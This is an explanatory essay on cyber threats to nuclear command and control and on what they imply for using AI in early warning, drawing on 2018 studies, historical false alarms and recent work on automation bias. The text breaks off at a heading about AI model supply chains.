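# Cyber threats to nuclear command and control as a precedent for AI

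## Nuclear command and control and the three studies of 2018

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links through which a nuclear-armed state detects an attack, decides on a response and sends orders to its forces. Three works published in 2018 examined the possibility that hacking these systems could bring about the use of nuclear weapons or weaken deterrence, the threat of retaliation meant to keep an adversary from attacking. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, published Unal and Lewis's *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* in January. Futter's book *Hacking the Bomb* followed in April. In September the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, published Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer's *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*. The reasoning in these works has become relevant again because armed forces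 are now considering artificial intelligence for some NC3 tasks.

### From sensor to launch order

Most public information concerns the United States. Its warning chain begins with large ground radars and with satellites whose infrared sensors detect the hot plume of a rising missile. Both send data to a network of warning, intelligence, weather and space-control centres, where staff judge whether the readings show an attack. Under a rule called dual phenomenology, two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellite and radar, must confirm the warning. If both do, Unal and Lewis explain, a missile threat conference brings together senior leaders, the secretary of defense and US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces. The president has the final authority.

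An emergency action message then carries the order to missile crews, bombers and submarines. It travels over several kinds of link, only some of which would keep working after an attack. The recipients have to authenticate it, and a submarine that receives an order at an unexpected time must surface and validate it. The permissive action link, in effect a coded lock, also prevents anyone without the right code from arming the weapon.

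All of this may have to happen within minutes. Missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable to a first strike, so the United States and Russia keep the option of launch on warning, which means firing after they detect an attack but before it lands. A ballistic missile cannot be recalled once fired. According to Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, nearly 1,000 weapons were ready to launch within minutes in 2018.

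The political scientist Peter Feaver described the underlying problem in 1992 as the always/never dilemma. Leaders want weapons that always work when ordered and that nobody can ever use without authority. Futter's *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2016), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, starts its analysis of hacking from this dilemma. Measures that serve one goal tend to hurt the other. A permissive action link guards against unauthorised use, but a missing code could also block a legitimate order. Launch on warning protects the ability to retaliate but leaves less time to discover that a warning is false.

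Failures can occur without any attacker. In the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", very complex systems sometimes fail because of their complexity, and no amount of care removes every fault. The danger is greatest in tightly coupled systems, where one step follows another so quickly that nobody has time to catch a mistake. Futter argued that NC3 fits this description closely, especially in states that plan to launch on warning. He quoted the political scientist Scott Sagan, who wrote that from this perspective the absence of an accidental nuclear war is surprising. That absence can also be read as some evidence that the safeguards work better than the theory predicts.

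Much less is public about other countries. Unal and Lewis drew mainly on American information about command and control, Futter found very little data on accidents elsewhere, and NTI left other countries to a later phase of its work. General statements about "nuclear command" in this literature therefore mostly describe the United States. The Soviet Union built a back-up command system, Perimeter, which outsiders believed would answer a nuclear strike automatically, but a retired colonel of the Russian missile forces said that a crew still had to carry out the launch order. How much automation Russia has today is unclear. Analysts also think that China runs some of its nuclear and conventional forces through shared command systems. If so, an attack on the conventional side could look like an attack on the nuclear one.

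### The three works

Unal and Lewis worked in Chatham House's international security department, and their paper drew on a meeting of nuclear, cyber and AI specialists in July 2017. It lists thirteen areas of nuclear weapons systems that attackers might exploit. Four are communication links: between command centres, between allied command centres, from command stations to missiles, and from missiles back to the ground or to space. Five are streams of data on targets, weather and the position of launch platforms such as submarines. The other four are intelligence centres, transport, laboratories and assembly facilities, and robotic systems. The list has no separate entry for early-warning sensors, although the paper discusses them elsewhere. Unal and Lewis did not rank the thirteen areas because they reasoned that a successful attack on any of them could compromise a whole system. The list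 is a reasonable inventory, but it gives little help in deciding what to protect first.

Their central claim is that digital technology worsens dangers that nuclear weapons have always carried. A state may not know whether an intruder is already in its systems, and a leader cannot safely rely on a system that may be compromised. They therefore concluded that cybersecurity policies alone would not be enough.

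Futter, who taught international politics at the University of Leicester, wrote his 2016 paper as part of a larger project with funding from the UK's Economic and Social Research Council. *Hacking the Bomb* covers the same subjects in much the same order and very probably grew out of that project. He calls the subject the "cyber-nuclear nexus", meaning all the points where computers, and attacks on them, affect nuclear weapons and strategy. In the paper, he counted software errors and the people who operate the machines as part of the problem, along with attacks over the internet. According to its publisher, the book mainly argues that states should show restraint and not let "hacking the bomb" become a norm. The Arms Control Association's *December 2018 Books of Note* (2018) picked out the same argument and the claim that the cyber age requires a shift in how states think about, manage and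 control these weapons.

NTI convened a study group of former officials, military leaders and academics. The co-chairs were Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, Sam Nunn, a former US senator, and Des Browne, a former British defence secretary. The group met twice. In September 2016 it confirmed that the threat deserved concern and began to identify the systems at risk. In June 2017 it worked through four scenarios: a false warning of attack, a loss of communications, malicious code in a weapon, and the theft of a weapon after a cyberattack on its security systems. Members gave advice but did not have to agree with every part of the result. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer concluded that technical security alone could never provide sufficient confidence, and that governments should assume intruders may already have compromised their digital systems and change their nuclear policy and force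 posture accordingly.

These works overlap in their contributors and sources. Futter was a member of NTI's study group. Browne, one of its co-chairs, wrote the foreword to Futter's book. Both NTI and Futter's 2016 paper relied on a 2013 report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, and both cited an earlier study of nuclear near misses that Lewis had co-written. Agreement among these works therefore carries less weight than agreement among three separate investigations would.

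They differ over how much has changed. In 2016 Futter wrote that cyber threats complicate the existing difficulties of nuclear control and strategy "rather than fundamentally transforming them". He was not entirely consistent, since he wrote in his conclusion that the cyber challenge "both exacerbates and transforms" established nuclear problems. But he maintained that nuclear weapons would remain the ultimate guarantee of national security in the near future. In their foreword to Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, the co-chairs go further and ask whether the Cold War strategy of deterrence has "become dangerously obsolete".

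NTI left that question open, and its recommendations assume that the United States will keep a nuclear deterrent for as long as nuclear weapons are central to its security strategy. The question arises because deterrence requires a state to trust its own weapons and its adversary to expect them to work, and a hidden flaw could destroy both kinds of confidence. But an attacker who has planted such a flaw can seldom be sure that it will stop every weapon, and the remaining weapons could still do terrible damage. Neither work shows that doubt about the weapons had weakened deterrence by 2018, so Futter's more cautious formulation fits the evidence better.

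### Enabling and disabling attacks

The most useful distinction in this literature comes from Futter's 2016 paper, which sorts cyberattacks by purpose. An enabling attack is meant to cause a nuclear launch or explosion. The attacker might send a false launch order, or spoof an early-warning system by feeding it false information that appears to come from a legitimate source, so that leaders believe missiles are on the way. A disabling attack is meant to stop weapons or control systems from working as intended, for instance by jamming the channel that carries launch orders. The fourth chapter of the book appears to keep this division, since its title is a question about whether cyberattacks could lead to nuclear use or stop systems from working.

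The two types correspond to the two halves of Feaver's dilemma. Disabling attacks threaten the assurance that weapons will always work, and enabling attacks threaten the assurance that nobody will use them without authority. The two types also suit different attackers. A hostile state would usually want its opponent's weapons to fail and has little reason to provoke a launch against itself, whereas a terrorist group might want to start a war between two other parties. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer similarly thought that a non-state or third-party actor was the most plausible source of a false warning, and that a state was more likely to hide a real attack.

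Nearly all real examples are disabling attacks, and they come from outside nuclear forces. In 2007 Israel reportedly used a computer program called Suter to enter Syria's air-defence network and manipulate its sensors so that Israeli bombers could pass undetected. Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium-enrichment centrifuges, reached a plant that had no internet connection, probably through an infected USB drive.

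However, an attack meant to disable nuclear systems could instead lead to a launch. A state that suddenly loses its warning systems may suspect that a first strike is coming and fire before it loses its missiles. The victim may also be unable to tell what the intruder wants. Most known intrusions into nuclear-related computers have been espionage, but Futter pointed out that spying and preparing for sabotage often look the same to the victim.

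### How good is the evidence?

Secrecy limits all three works. Bandyopadhyay's *Book Review of "Hacking the Bomb"* (2021) notes that Futter could not verify some of his arguments because documents on nuclear control and national cyber capabilities are classified. Official statements do not settle how secure the US system is. The Defense Science Board wrote in 2013 that the United States could not be confident that its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated opponent. That year General Robert Kehler, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that much of the nuclear control system was old and that parts of it ran on direct wiring, which makes an outside attack very difficult. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review called the system "assured and effective". Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer replied that such an assessment could at best be true at one point in time.

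They also stated that, as of September 2018, nobody had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system. Undisclosed attacks may still have occurred. Eight months earlier, Unal and Lewis had cited press reports that the United States had infiltrated North Korea's missile systems and caused tests to fail.

NTI argued from accidents and from attacks on civilian systems rather than from known attacks on nuclear systems. For example, a hardware fault cut contact with 50 nuclear missiles in Wyoming in 2010, and NTI concluded that a cyberattack could have had the same result. Futter supported this kind of argument by quoting the computer scientist Peter Neumann, who said that an event which can happen by accident "often could be caused intentionally". The inference is reasonable but incomplete, because a fault reveals a weak point but does not show whether an outsider could reach it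 and do so at a moment of their choosing.

Several of the Chatham House examples rest on news reports. The claim that hackers got into German-owned Patriot missiles in Turkey in 2015 comes from technology news sites, and Patriot is a conventional air-defence weapon. The warning about the silos of the Minuteman, the American land-based nuclear missile, comes from a newspaper article by Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command. The paper also repeats reports that a new British aircraft carrier used the outdated Windows XP operating system, but adds that the Ministry of Defence said the ship's systems were up to date. These cases are reasons to investigate, but they prove little about nuclear command.

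The three studies make a good case that cyberattacks on nuclear command and control are possible, but none puts a number on the risk, so far as their published claims show. Unal and Lewis called the likelihood of attempted attacks "relatively high and increasing", but attempts can be frequent and still very rarely succeed. They conceded that the probabilities are hard to quantify and proposed describing threats, vulnerabilities and consequences qualitatively. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer offered rough comparisons, judging a forged launch order less credible than their other scenarios. Futter thought an attack that led to a launch or explosion was the least likely outcome and the worst.

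### AI in NC3 in 2026

The clearest uses of AI are in warning and analysis. American early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches with semi-automated tools, and human operators interpret the results, according to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit was seeking proposals for a *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, which would combine satellite images, radar, video and intelligence reports and make new data available within five seconds. The results would go to human operators and directly to automated command-and-control systems. Peck's *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile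 threats* (2026) presents the project as missile defence, so it is at most adjacent to NC3. Less is public about AI in nuclear planning and in the communications that carry orders. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is studying the integration of AI into NC3 as a whole, and Cortino's *IST at STRATCOM* (2026) describes how its staff took emerging findings to a Strategic Command symposium that summer. The US Air Force also wants an AI interface for Minuteman maintenance data, which now sit in 60 disconnected systems, as TechRadar reported in *Why the US Air Force wants AI*. The interface would support the missiles but would not be part of the command chain. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) describes human authority over the launch decision as a broad political principle that international agreements must still turn into operational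 safeguards.

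## False and missing information: spoofed sensors and mistaken AI

Leaders deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons rely on reports from sensors, computers and staff because they cannot see incoming missiles themselves. Unal and Lewis distinguished several ways an attacker could interfere with those reports. Jamming blocks a channel, for example by flooding it with traffic, so that information does not arrive. In data manipulation, the attacker alters genuine information before it reaches the missile system or its operators. In spoofing, the attacker invents the information.

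Jamming usually leaves a gap that people notice, whereas manipulated or spoofed information looks complete. Unal and Lewis singled out spoofing because it could "hijack decision-making". Spoofing is older than computer networks. In the early 1960s the United States spoofed Soviet air-defence radars in Cuba to test the equipment and its operators.

### A false warning and a dead telephone line

The first scenario NTI's study group worked through starts with a false warning. Tension with Russia is as high as at any time since the Cold War. In the middle of the night, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, show many missiles approaching. Everyone involved knows that someone may have spoofed the system, but the president has only minutes to respond, which is too little time to find out. The United States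 may lose a large part of its nuclear force if it waits and the attack is real, but it will start a nuclear war if it launches and the warning is false. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer thought that an attacker could produce such a warning by tampering with infrared sensors before delivery or by sending false alerts through the warning computers.

In the second scenario, communications fail during a crisis. Russian commanders receive an unlikely warning of incoming missiles and know that hackers recently tried to enter their systems. They try to call their American counterparts, but the lines are down. A similar attack could cut leaders off from the commanders who transmit orders, or crews from their missiles. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer supported this scenario partly with civilian cases. In 2003 the Slammer worm, a self-copying program that overloads networks, shut down safety displays at the Davis-Besse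 nuclear power station in Ohio for five hours. In 2015 attackers who struck Ukraine's power grid also blocked the power company's customer telephone lines, so information about the outage could not get through.

A false warning is much more dangerous when nobody can telephone the supposed attacker, so an adversary would have good reason to fake a warning and cut communications at the same time.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

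Futter dates the best-known American false alarm to October 1979. In his account, NORAD's computers reported a missile launched from a submarine off the west coast because a technician had loaded a war-game training tape. Archival documents show that he probably merged two events.

The first took place on 3 October, when a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon indicated that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the US national security adviser, joined the emergency call at four in the morning. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, wrote that NORAD kept repeating that it had "high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The duty officer decided against a higher alert because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact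 passed. Two days later the cause was still unknown. Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, thought a falling Soviet space object was a less likely cause than before, and noted that the software should have been able to tell such an object from a missile. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, nevertheless attributed the alarm to a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit.

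Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the training-tape incident of 9 November to President Carter in a report attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). A test scenario had entered the live warning display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false. But other command posts also received data directly from the sensors, and officers there noticed contradictions in less than a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. Officials ruled the warning false in under six minutes.

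The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) treats the story about the tape as a distortion of what happened. In its account, software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow passed into the regular display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Ten fighters took off during the alarm, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board.

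Investigators blamed the false alarm of 3 June 1980 on a faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that put NORAD's assessments into messages. NORAD constantly sent test messages in which the number of attacking missiles was zero, and the chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. Shortly before 2:30 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines, although NORAD's staff saw no launches. NORAD could not see the messages it was sending. When it ran the system in the same configuration on 6 June to find the fault, the false attack appeared again.

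Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer wrote that staff identified the 1980 alarm as false in the minutes before the president would have had to order retaliation. Their account makes war sound closer than the Senate investigation did. Hart and Goldwater reported that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The warning never led to a missile attack conference, the stage that brings in the president, and nobody had ever convened one. The senators said flatly that the country had not been close to nuclear war. Sagan was less confident, arguing that the outcome could have been worse if the alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis.

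### Sunlight in 1983 and silence in 2010

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 began with a sensor rather than a computer. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from a new satellite system. Shortly after midnight the system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors (*False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). The Soviet designers had chosen a viewing angle to keep out such light, but the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up near the autumn equinox.

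Petrov decided that nobody would start a war with just five missiles and took no action. How much depended on his decision is uncertain. Forden and colleagues call the Soviet launch arrangements of the time unclear, and Soviet forces were organised mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate, so a false warning need not have led directly to a launch.

On 23 October 2010, an accidental fault in Wyoming cut 50 Minuteman missiles off from their launch control centres for about 45 minutes, much as jamming would. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the signals the centres use to check each missile's condition had fallen out of step and blocked the link. Futter relayed a suggestion that the missiles could have been open to an unauthorised launch during that time. However, *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reported the official view that there was no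 sign of malicious activity, that back-up systems were working and that an airborne control centre could have launched the missiles if the president had ordered it.

### Could an attacker do the same on purpose?

The details of these incidents both weaken and strengthen Futter's and NTI's inference that an attacker could cause similar ones deliberately.

Staff rejected the 1980 alarm because the numbers kept changing, different command posts saw different attacks, and the sensors showed no attack. To make leaders believe a false warning, an attacker would have to send consistent false data through several separate channels at the right moment, which is much harder than breaking one chip. The Wyoming failure also affected only one link, so an attacker trying to stop a launch would have had to disable the back-ups too.

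A deliberate false warning would not look random. The November 1979 alarm suggests how convincing one could be, because it came from a simulation of a Soviet attack and NORAD's staff had to take it seriously. An attacker could also wait for a crisis. Accidental false alarms are therefore a poor guide to how often a deliberate one would succeed, and they probably make it look easier to stage and to recognise than it would be.

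### Why two sensors may be worth little more than one

In 1979 and 1980 the main protection was independent information. The two-sensor rule, called dual phenomenology, also depends on independent information. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a shared fault can weaken the rule.

Suppose that each of two sensors gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000 and detects 99% of real attacks, and that the probability of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. Over 10 million days there would be 100 attacks. If the sensors fail independently, both would detect 98 of these attacks, and both would give a false alarm on the same day once in a million days, or 10 times in all. About 91% of the 108 double alarms would therefore be real. With a single sensor, only about 1% of alarms would be real, because it would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

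A fault that sets off both sensors at once, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per day, would add 1,000 false double alarms.

| Over 10 million days | Independent sensors | Sensors with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks that both sensors detect | 98 | 98 |
| False alarms from both sensors | 10 | 1,010 |
| Probability that a double alarm is real | about 91% | about 9% |

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly independent safeguards fail together. The shared fault in this example occurs a tenth as often as a false alarm from either sensor, yet it causes nearly all the false double alarms. Better sensors would hardly help, because even if each gave a tenth as many false alarms, the probability that a double alarm is real would still be about 9%. For that probability to reach even 50%, the shared fault would have to occur less often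 than about once in 300 years, and no test programme could run long enough to confirm such a rate directly.

The result also depends on how likely an attack seems beforehand. In a crisis, leaders might reasonably put the probability of an attack that day at 1 in 1,000. The same double alarm, with the same shared fault, would then be about 91% likely to be real. This is one reason NTI set its false warning in a period of high tension. If an attacker faked a warning at such a moment, leaders would be ready to believe it, and the calculation would mislead them because it includes only accidental faults.

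AI that merges sensor data could introduce a shared fault of this kind. A model might receive satellite and radar readings, discard what it classifies as noise and give officers a single assessment. If it mistakes a natural event for a launch, it may then interpret an ambiguous radar reading as a missile. The officers would see what looks like a confirmed attack, although the sensors never independently agreed. Using two models would not remove the problem if developers had trained both on the same simulated attacks, since both could make the same mistake.

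The system of 1980 had a partial defence against this. Satellites and one type of radar sent data about submarine-launched missiles both directly to all four main command posts and through NORAD. The other sensors sent data only to NORAD. After the June alarms, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command was told to compare the direct data with NORAD's version, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. Officers who see only an AI system's merged picture have no direct data to compare it with.

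### Who believes the machine?

Unal and Lewis warned in 2018 that over-reliance on autonomous systems could produce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They applied the term to machines as well as people, since one automated system may act on another's data without checking it. This risk applies to any AI tool that sends its results directly to other software.

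The clearest recent evidence about people in the armed forces is fairly reassuring. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) examined human and AI-based decisions in national security, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) adds what it describes as the first direct experimental evidence from a military population. The 2026 study finds that a group from the US Military Academy had better calibrated views of AI than the general public and was less susceptible to automation bias. It concludes that training in decision-making, and in AI specifically, can reduce the risk.

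The finding that officers are less susceptible than the public is good news, but it does not show how often a trained officer would accept a false warning with a few minutes to decide. It also leaves out the president, who makes the final decision but may have no such training and may be closer to the general public in this respect. *What is Human in Judgment?* adds that automation bias is not the only source of risk from AI in military decisions. Senior levels of an organisation can make poor choices about AI even if individual operators are careful, and the paper suggests studying this through experiments with teams.

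People can also trust a machine too little. Hart and Goldwater praised the staff who rejected the 1980 alarm but asked whether they could have dealt with a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first. False warnings were common enough to encourage this mistake. The command posts held 78 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America in 1979 and another 69 in the first half of 1980. After the November 1979 alarm, Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". Users could similarly learn to ignore an AI system that raised many false alarms, or stop checking one that was almost always right.

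### Errors without an intruder

Nobody attacked the warning systems in 1979, 1980 or 1983, so better protection against hackers would not have prevented the false alarms in those years. It will not prevent many AI errors either, which makes the comparison with hacking less useful here. Security measures can show that data came from the right sensor and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the software interpreted it correctly.

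Unfamiliar inputs are an obvious difficulty. In 1983, a working satellite detected real sunlight that the system's designers had not foreseen. According to Forden and colleagues, the Russians later modified their system to filter out such events and built up a valuable record of natural phenomena. A model trained on that record might well recognise the glare over Montana, but it could still fail on a phenomenon that nobody has recorded. A mass nuclear attack would also be unfamiliar, because none has ever taken place and developers have to rely on test launches and simulations.

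Petrov also relied on an assumption that did not come from the sensor data, that a real American attack would be much larger. Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the political and military context needed to decide whether the launch is a threat. Petrov's assumption could have been wrong, since a state might begin with a small strike, but another officer could at least have understood and challenged his reasoning. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions and so cannot be certain that its assessment is right. In June 1980 the staff could see that the attack appeared only in messages from NORAD, but a model's unexplained assessment might give them no similar clue that it was wrong.

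Bad advice is dangerous even when a human makes the decision. Agahi cites a case from conventional war, the strike of 28 February 2026 on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. The US military was using AI in that campaign to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which made targeting much faster. Agahi uses the case to show the danger of relying on AI assessments without adequately verifying the intelligence behind them. Targeting differs from missile warning, but in both the people in charge have to check a machine's conclusion quickly.

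### The case for AI in early warning

The same history provides a good argument for using AI, because people and older software made mistakes that better software might have prevented. The 1979 radar software was supposed to distinguish falling space objects from missiles and, if Hart and Goldwater were right about the cause, it failed. Machine learning might improve this kind of classification, and Northrop Grumman's software for the Space Force has a similar purpose.

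Agahi describes other possible uses of AI. It could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to faulty equipment. It could also go through satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than human analysts. That speed could matter because Hart and Goldwater put the flight time of a land-based missile at about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles could arrive sooner. With a warning like the one Odom received, saving even two minutes would give leaders noticeably longer to think.

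There is still little evidence for these benefits. Agahi relies on proposals and on software that was in development in 2024, and gives no test results comparing false alarms or missed attacks with and without AI. American satellites were already comparing infrared signatures in 1980, and Hart and Goldwater explained that other events in the atmosphere and on the ground could look similar to launches. Designers had to make the system sensitive enough to catch every launch, so it also picked up many events that turned out to be harmless. AI may improve that trade-off but is unlikely to eliminate it.

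There is also little operational experience to learn from. Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continued in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity.

Checking for faulty equipment has the strongest case of the uses Agahi lists. A separate program that checked for malfunctions could have detected in June 1980 that NORAD's messages did not match the sensor data. Such a program would reduce the risk of a shared fault as long as officers could still see the original readings. A model that replaced those readings with its own assessment could increase the risk, even if it were usually more accurate than either sensor.

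## Hidden flaws in components: planted code and opaque AI models

A chip that failed by chance caused the false alarm of June 1980. An adversary could build a chip that fails on command and get it into military equipment before delivery. Security specialists call such tampering a supply-chain compromise, whether it happens before a part or program reaches its user or later, during servicing.

According to Unal and Lewis, an altered chip could send out data while appearing to work normally, corrupt the data it handles, or simply stop. An attacker could make similar changes to firmware, the basic software stored inside a device. Software companies often keep a private way into their products to repair faults, and hackers who discover it can use it too. Submarines have little contact with outside networks while submerged, but the technicians who service them in dock connect test equipment that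 may carry malicious code.

Private companies do much of the work on nuclear weapons in the United States and Britain. Hackers breached the defence companies General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman several times in 2010 and Lockheed Martin in 2011. Unal and Lewis add that companies have reasons to hide such attacks, such as protecting their share prices and avoiding lawsuits, so governments struggle to judge the damage. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer note that many key weapon components come from secure factories, but they think it unsafe to assume that NC3 parts are immune.

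The Chatham House paper's most concrete example is the Unha-3, a North Korean rocket. Most of the components that investigators recovered after a 2012 test came from Britain, the United States and South Korea, and UN sanctions did not cover them. A UN panel also identified foreign pressure transmitters and a filter against camera interference. Unal and Lewis concluded that North Korea's missile programme was open to infiltration, at least through its suppliers. An intelligence service might have had a chance to alter parts on their way to the rocket, but the debris does not show that anyone did. A simple filter may also contain no software to infect.

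Intelligence services have tried this kind of sabotage elsewhere. Futter describes how the CIA supplied Soviet industry with defective chips and rewritten software in the 1980s. A former US Air Force secretary later claimed that the operation caused a huge pipeline explosion in 1982, but a KGB veteran denied this. In the 1990s the United States and Israel modified vacuum pumps that Iran had bought so that they would break down.

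### Stuxnet and isolated networks

Air-gapping a computer system, or isolating it from outside networks, blocks the most obvious route for an attack. Stuxnet still got into Iran's Natanz plant, probably because an employee unwittingly carried it inside. In Futter's account, the malware first attacked the valves that let uranium gas into the centrifuges and later the converters that set their speed. One of the planners told the journalist David Sanger that the Iranians were supposed to blame "bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence".

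The United States has had the same problem. In 2008 an infected USB stick left in a car park led to a breach of classified American networks. Information can also be taken out of an isolated computer, as researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel showed in 2016 by using the sound of the machine's cooling fans.

Unal and Lewis concluded that states should stop relying on air gaps and add other layers of security. Isolation still makes an attack much harder, because the attacker needs a person or an object to carry the code in and may be unable to correct it afterwards. Stuxnet's makers had to monitor and map the plant before they could attack it.

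### A saboteur on the assembly line

The third scenario that NTI's study group examined involves a company that assembles digital components for nuclear weapons or the missiles and aircraft that carry them. An adversary gets past the company's background checks and adds malicious code, which can go unnoticed until someone activates it, perhaps at the height of a crisis. The weapons might fail, and their owner would lose confidence in the rest.

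Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer thought that the discovery of such code was perhaps more likely than its use, and more dangerous. Leaders who found it during a crisis would not know what the adversary intended, whether other weapons contained the same code, or whether more attacks were coming. The uncertainty would be worse if the code were in a satellite that served both nuclear and conventional forces. In the most extreme and least likely case, the discovery could encourage the adversary to strike, or push the United States to use its weapons before it lost them.

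They added that a false but credible claim to have planted malware could have the same effect as planting it. Such a claim is hard to make credible, however, because a vague threat sounds like a bluff and a detailed one lets the victim know where to look. A false claim would work best if it concerned components that nobody can inspect quickly, such as those sealed inside a warhead, and came with some proof of access, such as a stolen design document.

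### Why the attacker keeps quiet

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) explain in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* why a hidden intrusion could make war more likely. A state can parade its missiles because knowing about them hardly helps anyone stop them. This supports deterrence, since both sides can see how destructive a war would be. A cyberattack, however, depends on a weakness that the victim has not noticed. Stuxnet, for example, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. An attacker who has disabled an opponent's weapons therefore risks losing that advantage by revealing it.

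Suppose a small nuclear state has 20 missiles and its rival has planted code that will disable 18 of them. In a crisis, the small state expects its rival to back down rather than risk 20 nuclear strikes. The rival expects two at most and sees less reason to give way. The small state might accept a compromise if it knew about the code, but it would also start repairing its missiles, so the rival keeps the code secret. Both governments then take risks that at least one of them would avoid if it knew the facts.

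For the same reason, an attacker has an incentive to use an intrusion rather than threaten to use it. Documents obtained by an East German intelligence officer describe an alleged American programme called Canopy Wing, which included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to issue false commands in computer-simulated voices. Gartzke and Lindsay reasoned that such methods would have worked only once and achieved little without a simultaneous strike on Soviet nuclear forces.

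They then considered what would happen in a crisis depending on whether there had been an intrusion, whether the victim had detected one and whether the victim had repaired the damage. A victim can also "detect" an intrusion that never happened, because of a false alarm or a deliberate deception.

| What the victim knows and does | No real intrusion | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Detects nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely because the victim is overconfident |
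| Detects an intrusion but cannot repair it | The adversary can bluff, or the victim feels pressure to use its weapons | The adversary can coerce the victim, or the victim feels pressure to use its weapons |
| Detects an intrusion and believes it has repaired it | Mutual suspicion grows | Mutual suspicion grows |

Gartzke and Lindsay consider an undetected intrusion more dangerous, whereas Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer worry more about discovery. A victim that discovers an intrusion learns that it is weaker than it thought, which could lead it to compromise or to panic. North Korea, for example, has a 2022 law that threatens pre-emptive nuclear war if its leaders judge that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is coming. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) describes this as one of several questions on which the literature contradicts itself. She attributes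 the disagreement partly to untested assumptions about how leaders would react. Researchers have found little evidence that past cyberattacks caused escalation, but those attacks did not involve nuclear command systems in a crisis.

War games offer some indirect evidence. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, found that the greater danger came from attackers who trusted their cyber weapons too much and so planned more aggressive strikes on the other side's nuclear forces. Gartzke and Lindsay focused on the victim's overconfidence, but in both cases leaders misjudge how many weapons will work. The war games also suggested that vulnerable states might delegate launch authority in advance or automate more of the process, so fear of hacking could become a reason to bring AI into nuclear command.

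Futter describes a wider "cyber-nuclear security dilemma". A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. A state may enter a rival's command network only to watch for signs of attack, but the rival may mistake this for preparation for sabotage and put its forces on higher alert. Suspicion alone can have the same effect, because neither government can prove its own systems are clean. Futter expected the dilemma to complicate future crises and to make the United States and Russia less willing to reduce their arsenals. The size of the effect is unknown. Gartzke and Lindsay thought cyber operations against nuclear command slightly increased a risk that was still minuscule.

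### The protection of old equipment

Much of this reasoning assumes that attackers can get in, and old equipment can make that difficult. For instance, the direct wiring that General Kehler described to Congress gave a remote hacker no network to enter. A former official told Futter that Britain's nuclear firing chain "is protected precisely because it is so outdated". Older systems also tend to run simpler programs, which have fewer places where flaws could go unnoticed.

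Modernisation removes some of this protection. Futter argued that faster and more capable systems also give attackers more ways in, and he noted that the United States was moving towards more "internet like" systems for nuclear command. Keeping the old equipment indefinitely is also risky. Admiral Cecil Haney, Kehler's successor at Strategic Command, told Congress in 2015 that the risk to the mission was increasing as key parts aged. Old systems also need spare parts, and direct wiring does not protect them from a replacement chip that someone has altered.

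### The supply chain of an AI model

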